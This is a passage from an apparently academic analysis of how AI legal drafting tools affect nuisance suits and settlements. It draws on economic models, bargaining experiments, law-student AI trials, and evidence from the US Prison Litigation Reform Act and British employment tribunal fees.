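Some of the extra suits will be sound. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025) starts from the observation that individuals never vindicate most of their legal claims, because the legal system is too hard for them to use. If that is right, cheap drafting could bring a great many sound claims to court.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. A lawyer is more expensive but wins more often. AI lowers the cost of drafting for oneself without changing the odds of winning. In the model, people abandon smaller claims, handle mid-sized ones themselves and take larger ones to a lawyer. AI leads them to handle some claims themselves that they would otherwise have abandoned or taken to a lawyer.

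Suppose, for example, that a lawyer charges $15,000 and wins 70 percent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 40 percent of the time and spends $4,000 worth of effort on drafting. She would represent herself for any claim worth between $10,000 and about $36,700. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $400, that range becomes $1,000 to about $48,700. Of the people who now represent themselves because of AI, those with claims below $10,000 would previously have given up, and those with claims above $36,700 would have hired a lawyer. The second group adds no new disputes, but a lawyer might have advised some of them to drop the matter.

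The model has no defendant, so it includes no settlement or bluffing, but lower costs can still make weak claims worth pursuing. For someone with a 3 percent chance of winning, the smallest claim worth pursuing alone falls from about $133,000 to about $13,000. That person may be trying to win the case, not to extract a settlement.

### Cheap continuation

In the calculations for cheap filing, the claimant drops her suit once the company responds, because continuing would cost her $10,000. AI can lower that cost too. After filing, a pro se litigant has to oppose motions and exchange discovery requests, and much of that work is writing. *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, says that before generative AI such plaintiffs struggled to follow the rules, produce much written discovery or argue motions effectively.

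Suppose her continuation cost falls to $200. Her expected award is $600, so she now gains $400 on average by going on to judgment, which makes her threat credible. She will accept no less than $400. The company would pay up to $15,600, because if it refuses, it now faces the whole $15,000 defence cost as well as the expected award. Splitting the difference equally gives a settlement of $8,000, of which she clears $7,575.

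Previously, the company would consider paying $15,600 to a claimant with this claim only if she had a reputation for litigating at a loss. If continuing the suit costs her little, she doesn't need that reputation, because she wouldn't lose money by litigating.

| Filing cost | Continuation cost | First response | Whole defence | Settlement | Claimant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,405 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $595 |
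| $425 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $3,575 |
| $425 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 | $1,075 |
| $425 | $10,000 | $800 | $7,800 | $400 | −$25 (no suit) |
| $425 | $200 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | $7,575 |
| $425 | $200 | $800 | $7,800 | $4,400 | $3,975 |
| $425 | $200 | $800 | $1,500 | $1,250 | $825 |

Cheap continuation may matter more than cheap filing because it takes away the company's best defence, which is to end a weak suit by responding to it. While continuing is expensive for the claimant, an $800 response is enough to deter filing. Once continuing is cheap, the claimant can carry on after the response, and the suit is still profitable even if AI cuts the company's cost of fighting the whole case to a tenth of what it was.

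The effect would also be abrupt. If the continuation cost falls from $10,000 to $700, the settlement stays at $4,000 because the claimant would still drop the suit. At $500, her threat to continue is credible and the settlement jumps to $7,850. Gradual improvement in AI could therefore leave settlements of a given kind of claim almost unchanged for years and then nearly double them.

A continuation cost of $200 is realistic only for a case that a judge can decide on paper. A trial takes the claimant away from work for days and may require an expert witness. But she can gain from cheap paperwork even if she would never go to trial. Suppose that after the company's $8,000 response, she can spend $50 on discovery requests that would cost the company $4,000 to answer. The two sides would then settle for about $2,000. At the start of the case, the company therefore expects to pay about $10,000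 if it fights, and the claimant expects to receive about $2,000. Splitting the difference gives a settlement of about $6,000, which is 50% more than the original $4,000.

Bone thought such one-sided stages were rare, but AI could make them common. Early signs suggest that pro se litigants are doing more after filing. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that total docket entries from the first 180 days of pro se federal cases had more than doubled by mid-2025 from the average before generative AI, partly because there were more cases.

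The $8,000 figure assumes an equal split, which Schwartz and Wickelgren would dispute. In their account, a defendant that loses nothing by waiting need offer only what the claimant could gain by continuing. That is $400 here, and she would not spend $425 to get it. The prediction therefore depends on whether the company has to keep spending while the two sides negotiate. In a court with firm deadlines it usually does, which supports a figure well above $400.

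When continuing a suit costs little, weak claims and sound small claims also settle differently. Take two claims with the same expected award of $2,000, one a 2 percent chance of $100,000 and the other an unpaid $2,000 bill that the customer plainly owes. Either would cost $20,000 to defend. If continuing costs the claimant $200, both claimants can credibly threaten to go on, and both would accept $1,800. The customer can end the dispute by paying the $2,000, so the bill settles for between $1,800 and $2,000. The long shot has no similar cap. If the parties split the gains from settling equally, it settles for $11,900, about six times its expected award.

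Thompson concluded that weak suits would not affect the development of the law because they never go to trial. That holds for Oliver, who is certain to lose. But a claimant with a 3 percent chance of winning and almost no costs has no reason to drop the suit before trial, so courts could end up ruling on many more weak claims.

### When defendants cannot tell which claims are weak

Cheap filing should raise the share of claimants who are bluffing. In Bebchuk's model, that leads the defendant to offer everyone less.

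Offers fall further if AI also reduces the defendant's costs. Suppose AI cuts the defendant's trial cost in the earlier illustration of his model from $15,000 to $5,000. With a fifth of claimants bluffing, the best offer falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and the share of genuine claimants who go to trial rises from 62.5 to 87.5 percent. The defendant stops making offers when bluffers exceed about 27 percent of claimants, rather than 38 percent. Genuine claimants therefore lose settlements both because more claimants are bluffing and because a trial costs the defendant less.

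In Katz's model, where people decide whether to fake a claim, cheaper filing does not increase the number of fakers who sue. That number depends on how many Mary, the grocer in Bone's example, will tolerate before she starts refusing to settle, and her costs have not changed. Mary instead refuses more often, because the chance of a settlement has to leave fakers indifferent about filing. If the cost of filing falls from $1,000 to $425, that chance drops from 3.3 to 1.4 percent, and nearly all the genuine claimants have to go to trial.

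This prediction applies only if there were already enough fakers to make Mary refuse some claims. If fakers were rare because few people knew how to file, cheap drafting would first increase their number.

Cheap continuation also changes the pool of claimants, because some bluffers can now credibly threaten to go on even though their claims are no better. A defendant that correctly estimates its odds in court could then still underestimate how many claimants will continue.

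*The New Pro Se* (2026) offers some evidence on the quality of the claims being filed. Courts dismissed complaints that a text detector classed as probably written in part by AI more often than other complaints. One explanation it considers is that easier drafting lets people file cases they would not otherwise have brought. Another is that AI supplies citations and polish without the facts that federal courts look for. Only the first explanation implies that the underlying claims have become weaker.

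### Refusing to settle

In the running example, the company could once make filing unprofitable by unpredictably refusing to settle slightly more than 15 percent of weak claims. At a filing cost of $425, a claimant needs only an 11 percent chance of a $4,000 settlement to break even, so the company has to refuse about 89 percent. If the court waives the fee, the company has to refuse almost all of them.

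If a company refuses to settle and the claimant sues anyway, the company spends $8,000, twice what the settlement would have cost. Refusing every weak claim therefore saves money only if it deters more than half of the people who would have sued. A high-volume plaintiff will notice after a few refusals and look for easier targets, but someone who sues once, without a lawyer, may never hear about the refusals. An AI system with access to court records might tell her that the company always fights, though those records seldom show what a company paid in settlement.

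If most of the new weak suits come from one-time filers, a company's reputation for toughness will be much less useful than it was against lawyers who brought many similar cases. It would be less useful still if claimants could continue their suits cheaply. A claimant with a fee waiver, a 3 percent chance of winning $20,000 and a continuation cost of $200 expects to gain nearly $400 by going to judgment, so she would sue even if she knew that the company never settled.

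A repeat defendant spends less per claim when the claims are alike. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example of 1,000 related suits, sharing the preparation lowers the average cost of defence to $70 per suit. The federal filing fee is several times that, so even if drafting is free, a claimant who pays the fee and would drop the suit after a response has no reason to file. Weak claims should be more profitable where each one requires its own investigation.

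### Predicting the outcome

AI could also change what each side believes about the case. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models a firm that sells a perfect prediction of the verdict. A claimant who buys it will reveal good news, so the defendant will infer bad news if she stays silent. The same is true when the defendant buys it. Either way, both sides learn the verdict in advance, and they settle or the claimant drops the case.

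When the two sides agree on the odds, neither buys the prediction, because they can settle without paying for it. When they disagree enough to go to trial, one of them may buy it, which makes the trial unnecessary. In the earlier example of the $100,000 loss, the parties would go to court if AI more than halved the cost of litigation, but a sufficiently accurate prediction would lead them to settle again. Thompson's forecast of more trials therefore depends on drafting tools having a larger effect than predictive ones.

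Casey and Niblett's *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (2020) considers algorithms that assist or replace judges. Its model of AI in settlement is simpler and omits the stage at which a party decides whether to reveal the prediction. Gans assumes a perfect prediction as a deliberate simplification. In *AI and the nature of disagreement*, Niblett and Yoon (2024) distinguish disputes about the facts, about the law and about how the law applies to the facts. They expect AI to help when the parties misunderstand how well-defined law applies, but it cannot establish facts such as whether a shop's floor was wet.

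Gans assumes that the claimant would go to trial if talks failed, so his results do not cover the original nuisance suit. In that suit, both sides already know that the claim is weak, and the company pays because a response costs $8,000. A more accurate forecast would not reduce that cost. It could help against a claimant who can threaten to continue only because continuing is cheap, since she would have no reason to spend even $200 on a claim she knew she would lose. It could also help a defendant pick out weak claims in a mixed pool, if their weakness is legal and does not depend on facts that only the claimant knows.

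### Predictions that data could refute

- If AI has lowered only the cost of filing, weak suits will become more common while payments on comparable filed claims stay about the same. A sustained rise in those payments, with defence costs unchanged, would count against this.
- If AI has made continuation cheap, pro se litigants will more often oppose motions to dismiss, send discovery requests and carry on until a judge rules. The prediction fails if they abandon cases as early as they did before 2022.
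- Where continuation has become cheap, nuisance settlements will rise towards the cost of a whole defence, and a cheaper first response will do little to reduce them. Insurers' records of payments and legal bills could test this.
- In Bebchuk's model, an influx of weak claims makes defendants offer less to people with strong ones. Settlement rates and amounts should therefore fall for strong claims in the categories where weak filings have grown most, and the model is wrong about these cases if they do not.
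- Katz's model implies that where fakers were already common, cheaper filing will reduce the rate of settlement without increasing the number of fake claims. A large increase in fake claims alongside a steady settlement rate would refute it.
- Thompson's model predicts more trials in disputes where both sides have lawyers and AI has cut their costs. If lawyers' hours and bills per case stay level while the volume of documents grows, the arms-race account fits better.
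- A defendant that starts refusing weak claims will see fewer suits from high-volume plaintiffs but little change in suits from one-time pro se litigants. An equal fall in both groups would show that news of the policy travels further than the models assume.
- Predictive tools will increase settlement mainly in disputes over how settled law applies. A similar increase in disputes that turn on contested facts would mean that the tools do more than Niblett and Yoon expect.

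## Controlled experiments on bargaining and on legal drafting

The models of nuisance suits assume that a claimant drops a suit if pursuing it would lose her money, and that a defendant who foresees this refuses to pay. Court records seldom contain enough information to test either assumption, but in a laboratory, researchers can set the value of each claim and see every offer. They typically assign volunteers to be claimants or defendants, let them bargain, and pay them according to the result. Other researchers have timed law students doing legal tasks with and without AI, and their results give some idea of how much cheaper a lawyer's work has become.

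### Claimants who do not drop losing suits

Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2022), in *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, tested the first assumption directly with a signalling game. The claimant knows how strong her case is and makes a demand, and the defendant has to infer the strength of the case from the demand. If every claimant would go to trial after a refusal, the defendant can safely accept a low demand, because it reveals a weak case. The defendant refuses high demands often enough to deter weak claimants from making them. Negative-expected-value suits should upset this pattern, because claimants with such suits would give up after a refusal. The defendant should then start refusing low demands too, which leaves claimants with no reason to make them.

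The arrangement persisted in the laboratory. Defendants refused low demands somewhat more often, but less often than the theory predicts, and disputes did not become more common. Defendants had reason to be cautious, because claimants dropped only three-quarters of their negative-expected-value suits.

A defendant that expects a quarter of such claimants to persist has a reason to pay all of them. In the running example, under Rasmusen's formula for stubborn claimants, the company would pay at most a quarter of $15,600, or $3,900, which barely covers the old filing cost of $3,405. At a filing cost of $425, a claimant could profit from pretending to be stubborn even if the company thought only 3 percent of claimants really were.

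The laboratory figure is probably too high for expensive cases. Continuing to judgment would cost the claimant in the running example $9,400 on average, and experimenters don't let volunteers lose that much. The figure may be more accurate for cases in which continuing costs a few hundred dollars.

Claimants with long shots may also overvalue them. *Prospect Theory, Risk Preference, and the Law* (Guthrie, 2003) applies prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, to legal questions. The theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, which is why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In a weak lawsuit, the claimant has a small chance of a large gain and the defendant faces a small chance of a large loss. The theory therefore predicts that the claimant will hold out for more than her expected award and that the defendant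 will be willing to pay more than that to avoid the risk.

Suppose both sides treat the 3 percent chance of $20,000 as if it were 6 percent. The company's upper limit rises only from $15,600 to $16,200, because nearly all of it is defence cost. But the claimant would now continue if doing so cost less than $1,200, instead of $600. Overweighting therefore matters mainly once AI has made continuing cheap. The evidence that people behave this way in lawsuits is mixed. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, tested how the framing of an offer affects settlement, and later experiments suggest that framing matters more than which side a person is on.

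### Fairness and the division of the savings

The $4,000 settlement in the running example assumes that the two sides equally split the $8,000 that a response would cost. Rosenberg and Shavell would give the claimant all of it, and Schwartz and Wickelgren would give her almost none. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, describes a relevant series by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. In each pair of students, one could choose how much money each received. In an early version, that student could take $11 or $12 alone, or agree with the other on an option that paid $14 in total. Nearly all pairs agreed on the $14 option. Many then split the money evenly, so the student in control left with $7, less than they could have taken without bargaining.

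Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the students thought winning a coin toss didn't justify taking more. In a later version, 61 percent of bargains ended in a nearly even split when the researchers said nothing about entitlement. The share fell to 32 percent when the controller had won a game and the researchers said the winner had earned the right. In a similar experiment by Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee, generous splits fell from 9 of 15 bargains to 1 of 9 when the gain from agreeing rose from $1 to $2. The numbers are tiny, but they make it risky to assume that generosity survives when thousands of dollars are at stake. A company that thinks a claimant invented her fall is also unlikely to think she has earned an equal share of the gain from settling.

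Fairness could also change what claimants disclose. In a screening game, such as Bebchuk's model of bluffing, the uninformed defendant makes the offer. Theory predicts that a claimant will never pay to prove her case is strong, because the defendant would keep the whole gain from settling. In *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game* (2015), Pecorino and Van Boening tested experimentally whether a sense of fairness would stop defendants from keeping it all. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Signaling and Screening Models of Litigation* (2018), they compared screening and signalling games that differed only in who made the final offer, and observed behaviour that the theory does not explain.

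In theory, when claimants in a signalling game can disclose their evidence, all those with strong cases should do so and all those with weak cases should stay silent. In the laboratory, 67 percent of strong claimants revealed their cases and 75 percent of weak ones stayed silent. The rate of failed settlement was 50 percentage points lower among strong claimants who disclosed than among those who stayed silent. This weakens Bebchuk's prediction that many weak claims will prevent genuine claimants from settling, at least where genuine claimants have evidence that is easy to show and hard to fake.

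### Fee rules and the cost of trial

Don Coursey and Linda Stanley's 1988 experiment, also in McAdams's review, had pairs of students bargain anonymously over 100 tokens they could later exchange for money. If they failed to agree, a random draw decided how to divide the tokens, and the trial used up 40 of them. The experiment compared the American rule, the English rule and a third rule, which made the claimant pay both sides' costs if she did no better at trial than the defendant's last offer.

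Subjects settled more often under the second and third rules than under the American rule. Settlements favoured the defendant more under the English rule than under the American rule only when the claimant's chance of winning was below 50 percent, as Thompson's formulas imply. When both sides have equal costs, the formulas put the middle of the settlement range lower under the English rule if the claimant is more likely to lose than win, and higher if she is more likely to win.

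The effect on how often people settle has not replicated as well. Main and Park (2000), in *The British and American Rules*, made the same comparison, and an earlier version, *The British American Rules*, reports no difference in the frequency of settlement. *Experiments on the Effects of Cost Shifting, Court Costs, and Discovery*, with 128 subjects, also found no difference when it compared the American rule with one that could shift costs to either side. Coursey and Stanley's pairs began with a dispute already under way, so their experiment cannot show whether a fee rule stops people from filing, which is the main reason for applying one to nuisance suits.

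Experiments have also produced mixed results on Thompson's prediction that cheaper litigation will mean fewer settlements. In an experiment reported in a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, subjects reached 35 percent more settlements when court costs were high than when they were low, which supports his prediction. But Stanley and Coursey found no such effect in a second experiment in 1990, and neither did George Loewenstein and colleagues in 1993.

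Loewenstein's experiment was the most realistic of the three. Students read 27 pages of testimony from an actual accident case and had half an hour to settle it. If they failed, the claimant received $30,560, the amount a judge had said the case was worth, and both sides paid legal costs. Before negotiating, the students wrote down what they thought the judge would award and what settlement would be fair. Disagreement between the two sides about fairness predicted failure to settle slightly better than disagreement about the award. McAdams suggests that this may be why legal costs made so little difference, because people judged fairness on the merits of the case alone. If real litigants do the same, halving their legal costs will change settlement rates less than Thompson expects.

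### Two readings of the same evidence

Both sides in Loewenstein's experiment had read the same testimony, but claimants predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did. In Thompson's model, two parties whose predictions differ by this much can settle only if a trial would cost them more than $14,527 combined. However, the gap was only $1.45 in real money, because each $10,000 of award was worth $1 to the students.

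Linda Babcock and the same colleagues then varied when students learned which side they were on. Pairs settled 94 percent of the time when they learned it after reading the case, but only 72 percent of the time when they learned it first, because each side had read the evidence in its own favour.

Predictive tools may not prevent as many trials as hoped. In Stanley and Coursey's second experiment, the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the trial, and subjects settled more often when they could draw more sample chips beforehand. Unlike the colour of a chip, testimony is open to interpretation, and Babcock's group suggested that more of it could even make settlement less likely. An AI prediction would resemble the chips only if both parties trusted it.

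None of these experiments had a defendant facing thousands of claims. An insurer has a reputation to protect, and its claims staff learn from experience what juries award, which should reduce their bias. Students settling a single case for a few dollars don't have that experience or a reputation to protect.

Lawyers may also help the two sides trust each other, a benefit that pro se litigants give up. Rachel Croson and Robert Mnookin had law students choose between lawyers known for cooperating and lawyers known for fighting. 76 percent chose cooperative lawyers when they could replace them after learning that their opponent had hired a fighter, compared with 17.5 percent when they could not.

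### How much time AI saves on legal work

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran what they describe as the first randomized trial of a language model's effect on human legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 Minnesota law students each did four tasks, two with OpenAI's GPT-4 and two without. One task was to draft a federal complaint alleging malicious prosecution, among other claims. GPT-4 cut the average drafting time by 24 percent, from 161 minutes to 122. With so few students, the true saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes.

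The complaints written with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Scores improved most for students who did badly on their other tasks, while the time saved was about the same for everyone. Choi and colleagues had given the students the legal elements of each claim, so the measured time doesn't include research. The students had also watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal work.

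*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of the 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two with neither (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). According to preliminary figures in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), o1-preview cut the time by 12 to 28 percent on five of the six tasks, and Vincent AI by 14 to 37 percent. Unlike GPT-4, both also clearly improved the work on four tasks, mostly related to litigation. The students' work contained 11 invented facts or sources when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI.

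The published article reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent. Saving 37 percent of the time raises output per hour by only 59 percent, so the larger figures evidently include gains in quality as well as speed. The time saved matters more than the quality for the price of a lawsuit. The gains were especially large for drafting persuasive letters, which a claimant needs to demand money, and for analysing complaints, which a defendant must do first.

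*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested 206 law students only on reading complaints. They worked 30 percent faster, with no loss of quality, when AI had highlighted the important passages. A one-sentence AI summary by itself made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting made the students slower than highlighting alone.

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the most recent trial, in which about 100 Minnesota students had up to 75 minutes to work out a legal rule from five sources on restrictions attached to personal property, an unfamiliar area. Some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that those with AI finished faster and did 50 to 70 percent better. They also did better when they later applied the rule without AI. But when everyone used AI to revise a memo,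 some of the strongest drafts got worse.

### What the savings do to a nuisance suit

These savings are for people with legal training, and they would still leave the cost of filing well above zero. In the running example, the lawyer's time accounts for $2,980 of the original filing cost. The table applies the 24 percent saving from the 2023 trial and the largest saving from the later trial to both the claimant's and the company's lawyers. It assumes an equal split and that lawyers pass their savings on to their clients.

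| Who drafts with AI | Filing cost | First response | Settlement | Claimant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3,405 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $595 |
| Both sides' lawyers, saving 24% | $2,687 | $6,072 | $3,036 | $349 |
| Claimant without a lawyer; company's lawyer saves 24% | $425 | $6,072 | $3,036 | $2,611 |
| Claimant without a lawyer; company's lawyer saves 37% | $425 | $5,040 | $2,520 | $2,095 |

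When both sides' lawyers save equally, the suit becomes less profitable for the plaintiff, since the settlement shrinks while the court fee stays the same. The plaintiff's large gains come from doing without a lawyer. To make filing unprofitable again, the company would have to cut its response costs by 89 percent, far more than the savings found in any of these trials.

Developers have since replaced all the models used in the trials, and Choi and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound. Current systems probably save lawyers more time, though a company's lawyer still has to check the draft.

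The trials are less informative about pro se litigants. Weaker students gained the most from GPT-4, which suggests that an untrained person might gain even more, but even the weakest student knew what a complaint should contain. The trials also did not test whether a chatbot encourages people to bring weak claims, because the researchers told every student what to write. To test that, researchers would have to give people disputes of known merit, let some consult a chatbot, and count how many in each group chose to sue.

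A person who asks a chatbot about her own dispute already knows which side she is on, and the chatbot usually gets only her account. It might point out weaknesses she has overlooked or turn her one-sided account into a confident legal argument, and Babcock's result gives some reason to expect the latter.

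## What happened when the price of suing was changed by law

The US Congress made prisoners pay court fees in 1996, and the British government made employees pay tribunal fees in 2013. Both groups had previously sued for free. These changes raised the price of suing, whereas AI lowers it, but how people responded still gives a rough idea of how many people a given cost keeps out of court, and whether those people had weak claims or merely small ones.

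### The Prison Litigation Reform Act

In 1995, people in US prisons and jails filed about 39,000 civil suits in federal court, nearly a fifth of the federal civil docket. Some prisoners alleged serious injury or medical neglect, while others wanted a phone call to a relative or the return of a book. Most had no lawyer, and those who couldn't afford the court fee did not have to pay it. State officials, the usual defendants, campaigned for a change, and Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in 1996.

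*Inmate Litigation* (Schlanger, 2003) describes how the Act works. A prisoner with any money in a prison account must pay the filing fee, which was $150 at the time, in instalments of 20 percent of monthly income. Prison jobs paid from under a dollar to a few dollars a day, so the fee could amount to months of wages. A prisoner who has had three suits or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally deficient must pay the whole fee in advance, unless the prisoner is in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Judges must also screen complaints against officials as early as possible, often before the defendant has received a copy, and can dismiss them without hearing from the prisoner.

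Besides raising the price of suing, the Act requires prisoners to exhaust the prison's own grievance procedure first, and many courts throw out a suit if the prisoner missed a grievance deadline or used the wrong form. It also limits what a losing prison has to pay the prisoner's lawyer.

Filings fell at once. The figures below come from *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases* (Schlanger 2021), which covers every such case in the federal district courts. A case counts as a success if it ended in a settlement, a voluntary dismissal (often in practice a settlement), or a win before or at trial, because the prisoner may have gained something from any of these.

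| Fiscal year | Suits filed | Suits per 1,000 prisoners | Success rate | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 39,053 | 24.5 | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| 1997 | 26,095 | 15.0 | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| 2006 | 22,464 | 10.0 | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 2012 | 22,636 | 10.1 | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| 2018 | 25,533 | 12.1 | 14.6% | 7.5% |

The filing rate dropped by 39 percent in two years and by 59 percent in eleven. It has since risen a little, but in 2018 it was still about half its level before the Act.

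### Which prisoners stopped suing

The Act's sponsors had promised that good cases would still be filed and still succeed. Many on the defendants' side think this happened. Todd Marti of the Ohio Attorney General's office, whom Schlanger quotes, wrote that the Act had spared courts and prisons thousands of meritless lawsuits. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, frivolous suits had also kept sound ones from getting proper attention.

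The success rate fell from 13.8 percent in 1995 to 9.1 percent in 2006. Filings fell 42 percent over the same period, so if the Act had removed only losing suits, the success rate would have risen to about 24 percent. Multiplying the success rate by the number of judgments gives about 5,400 successful suits in 1995 and 1,950 in 2006. Successful suits per 1,000 prisoners fell by about three-quarters, more than filings did.

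This does not prove that the fee itself kept sound claims out, because the Act also made sound claims harder to win. A good case now counts as a loss if the prisoner missed a grievance deadline. Prisoners also had lawyers less often. They had none in 83 percent of the suits that ended in 1996 and in 96 percent of those that ended in 2000. One jail supervisor told Schlanger that the Act had reduced suits only a little at his jail, and that its main effect was to leave prisoners without lawyers in cases that would once have had them. Some of the decline in success also came before 1996.

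Schlanger argues that the fee, like any other cost of suing, should deter small claims as well as weak ones. If a guard smashes a prisoner's radio as punishment for writing to a newspaper, the claim may be obviously sound but probably isn't worth the $150 fee. The fee is less effective at screening out weak claims, because claimants have to know their odds, and prisoners without lawyers seldom do. Schlanger therefore expected it to discourage larger claims with little regard to merit. She doesn't think it clearly bad that the fee would deter the radio case, since federal court is an expensive place to settle it.

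The later recovery in the success rate fits her account fairly well. By 2018 prisoners were suing half as often as in 1995 and succeeding in about the same share of suits, as would be expected if the Act had removed good and bad suits in similar proportions. But some sound claims were still failing because of the grievance rule in 2018, so the claims may have been better on average than those of 1995, as the sponsors wanted.

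The fee can't explain the whole fall in filings. The three-strikes rule was aimed at the small number of prisoners who had filed a great many suits. In one Illinois federal district, 1 percent of the prisoners who sued between 1977 and 1986 brought 17 percent of the suits. In Hawaii, nine prisoners brought 76 percent of the claims about prison conditions in 1994. The response also varied widely between states, although the federal fee was the same everywhere. Schlanger (2015), in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*, reports that between 1995 and 2012 the filing rate fell from 101.7 to 12.5 per 1,000 prisoners in Iowa, barely changed in California, and rose slightly in New York. In the states with the smallest declines, filings generally fell for some years and then rose again, and she could only guess why.

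The Act is less informative about nuisance settlements. Schlanger doubts that the models of Bebchuk, Katz, and Rosenberg and Shavell apply much to prisons. Prisons had staff who handled these suits routinely, and officials disliked settling with prisoners. In 1995, state attorneys general estimated that prisoner litigation cost about $80 million a year, or very roughly $2,000 per suit, including large cases about the running of whole prisons. Yet defendants settled only about one suit in sixteen. Prisoners evidently kept filing despite these refusals, as Bone expected of people who can sue at almost no cost.

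Bebchuk's model also implies that defendants should make better offers once weak claimants leave the pool. Settlement rates fell after 1996, even among the cases that survived the defendant's attempts to end them before trial. But the new grievance defence gave prisons another way to win, which could explain the fall, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

### British tribunal fees

Employment tribunals in Great Britain hear disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Claimants paid nothing to use them until July 2013, when the government introduced fees. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) describes the fees and the government's reasons for them. A single claimant with a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, paid £160 to file and £230 before the hearing, or £390 in all. For a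 more complex claim, such as one for unfair dismissal, the fees were £250 and £950, or £1,200 in all. The government said it wanted to move some of the cost from taxpayers to users, encourage earlier settlement, and discourage weak or vexatious claims.

People on low incomes could apply to have the fee reduced or waived, but not if they and their partner had £3,000 in savings. A tribunal would normally order a losing employer to refund the fee, though the court noted a significant possibility that the employer would not pay.

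Personnel Today, a trade magazine, reports that claims by single claimants fell by 66 percent in the first year and stayed near that level. The government had expected a smaller fall. Research on the civil courts suggested that tribunal users would not be very sensitive to price, so officials modelled a fall of between 1 and 5 percent for every £100 of fee. Even at 5 percent, claims would fall by only about 20 percent with a £390 fee and 60 percent with a £1,200 fee.

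The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts. In July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the fees unlawful, and they ended at once. Claims then rose again, which is further evidence that the fees had deterred people from claiming. In 2024 the government consulted on bringing back fees, in *Introducing fees in the Employment Tribunals and the Employment Appeal Tribunal*.

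### Which employees stopped claiming

A flat fee may deter people with a good chance of winning while letting weaker claims through. Suppose a claimant has a chance p of winning an award J and must pay a fee F, which she gets back if she wins. Ignoring her other costs, the claim is worth bringing if pJ is greater than (1 − p)F. Someone who faces a £390 fee and has a 40 percent chance of recovering £500 in wages expects to win £200 and lose £234 in fees, so she gives up. Someone who faces a £1,200 fee and has a 10 percent chance of winning £20,000 for unfair dismissal expects to win £2,000 and lose £1,080, so he goes ahead.

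The median award for unpaid wages in 2013 was £900, and a quarter of successful claimants received less than £500. If an employer refuses to refund the fee, a person owed £500 needs a 78 percent chance of winning to break even. The Supreme Court said a fee can prevent access to justice by making a claim "futile or irrational" to bring, even for someone who can afford it. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson, the court noted that claims for small sums and for remedies other than money had fallen most.

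The court contrasted this with the county courts, where fees for small claims rise with the amount at stake. Filing a £300 claim online cost £50. That fee still deters some small claims, but someone owed £300 has a good reason to sue.

Success rates also suggest that sound claims disappeared. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the government that the success rate had not changed markedly, so some claims that would have succeeded were no longer being brought. Chris Bryden and Michael Salter, both barristers, make the same argument in the New Law Journal's *Employment fees* against the view that the fees weeded out weak claims. The success rate would have nearly tripled if the fees had removed two-thirds of claims and all of those would have failed, but it would have stayed about the same if they had removed good and bad claims in equal proportion.

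The government read the figures differently. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* concluded that the fees had broadly met their objectives. From May 2014, anyone planning to make a claim had to contact Acas first, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes for free. More people were using Acas than had previously used voluntary conciliation and the tribunals combined, and Acas helped just under half of them avoid a tribunal. Heald (2017), then the courts minister, told Parliament that people had brought more than 92,000 disputes to conciliation or the tribunals in 2015–16, the most since the fees began.

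This weakens the inference from success rates. If employers settle the strongest claims through Acas, weaker claims reach the tribunal, and the success rate could stay flat even if the fees had removed mostly weak claims. But conciliation cannot explain the original fall in claims, because most of the first year had passed before it became compulsory. The slightly more than half whom Acas did not help also include people who gave up, some of whom may have had good claims.

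The courts disagreed about why people stopped claiming. The Court of Appeal, in a 2015 decision summarised in *Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v The Lord Chancellor*, could not safely rule out that all of them could have afforded the fee but chose not to pay it. The Supreme Court thought the fall in claims was too sharp and too lasting to be explained that way. The distinction matters less for economics, since both kinds of claimant stop suing when the price rises, but it matters for AI because free drafting doesn't help someone who can't afford the fee.

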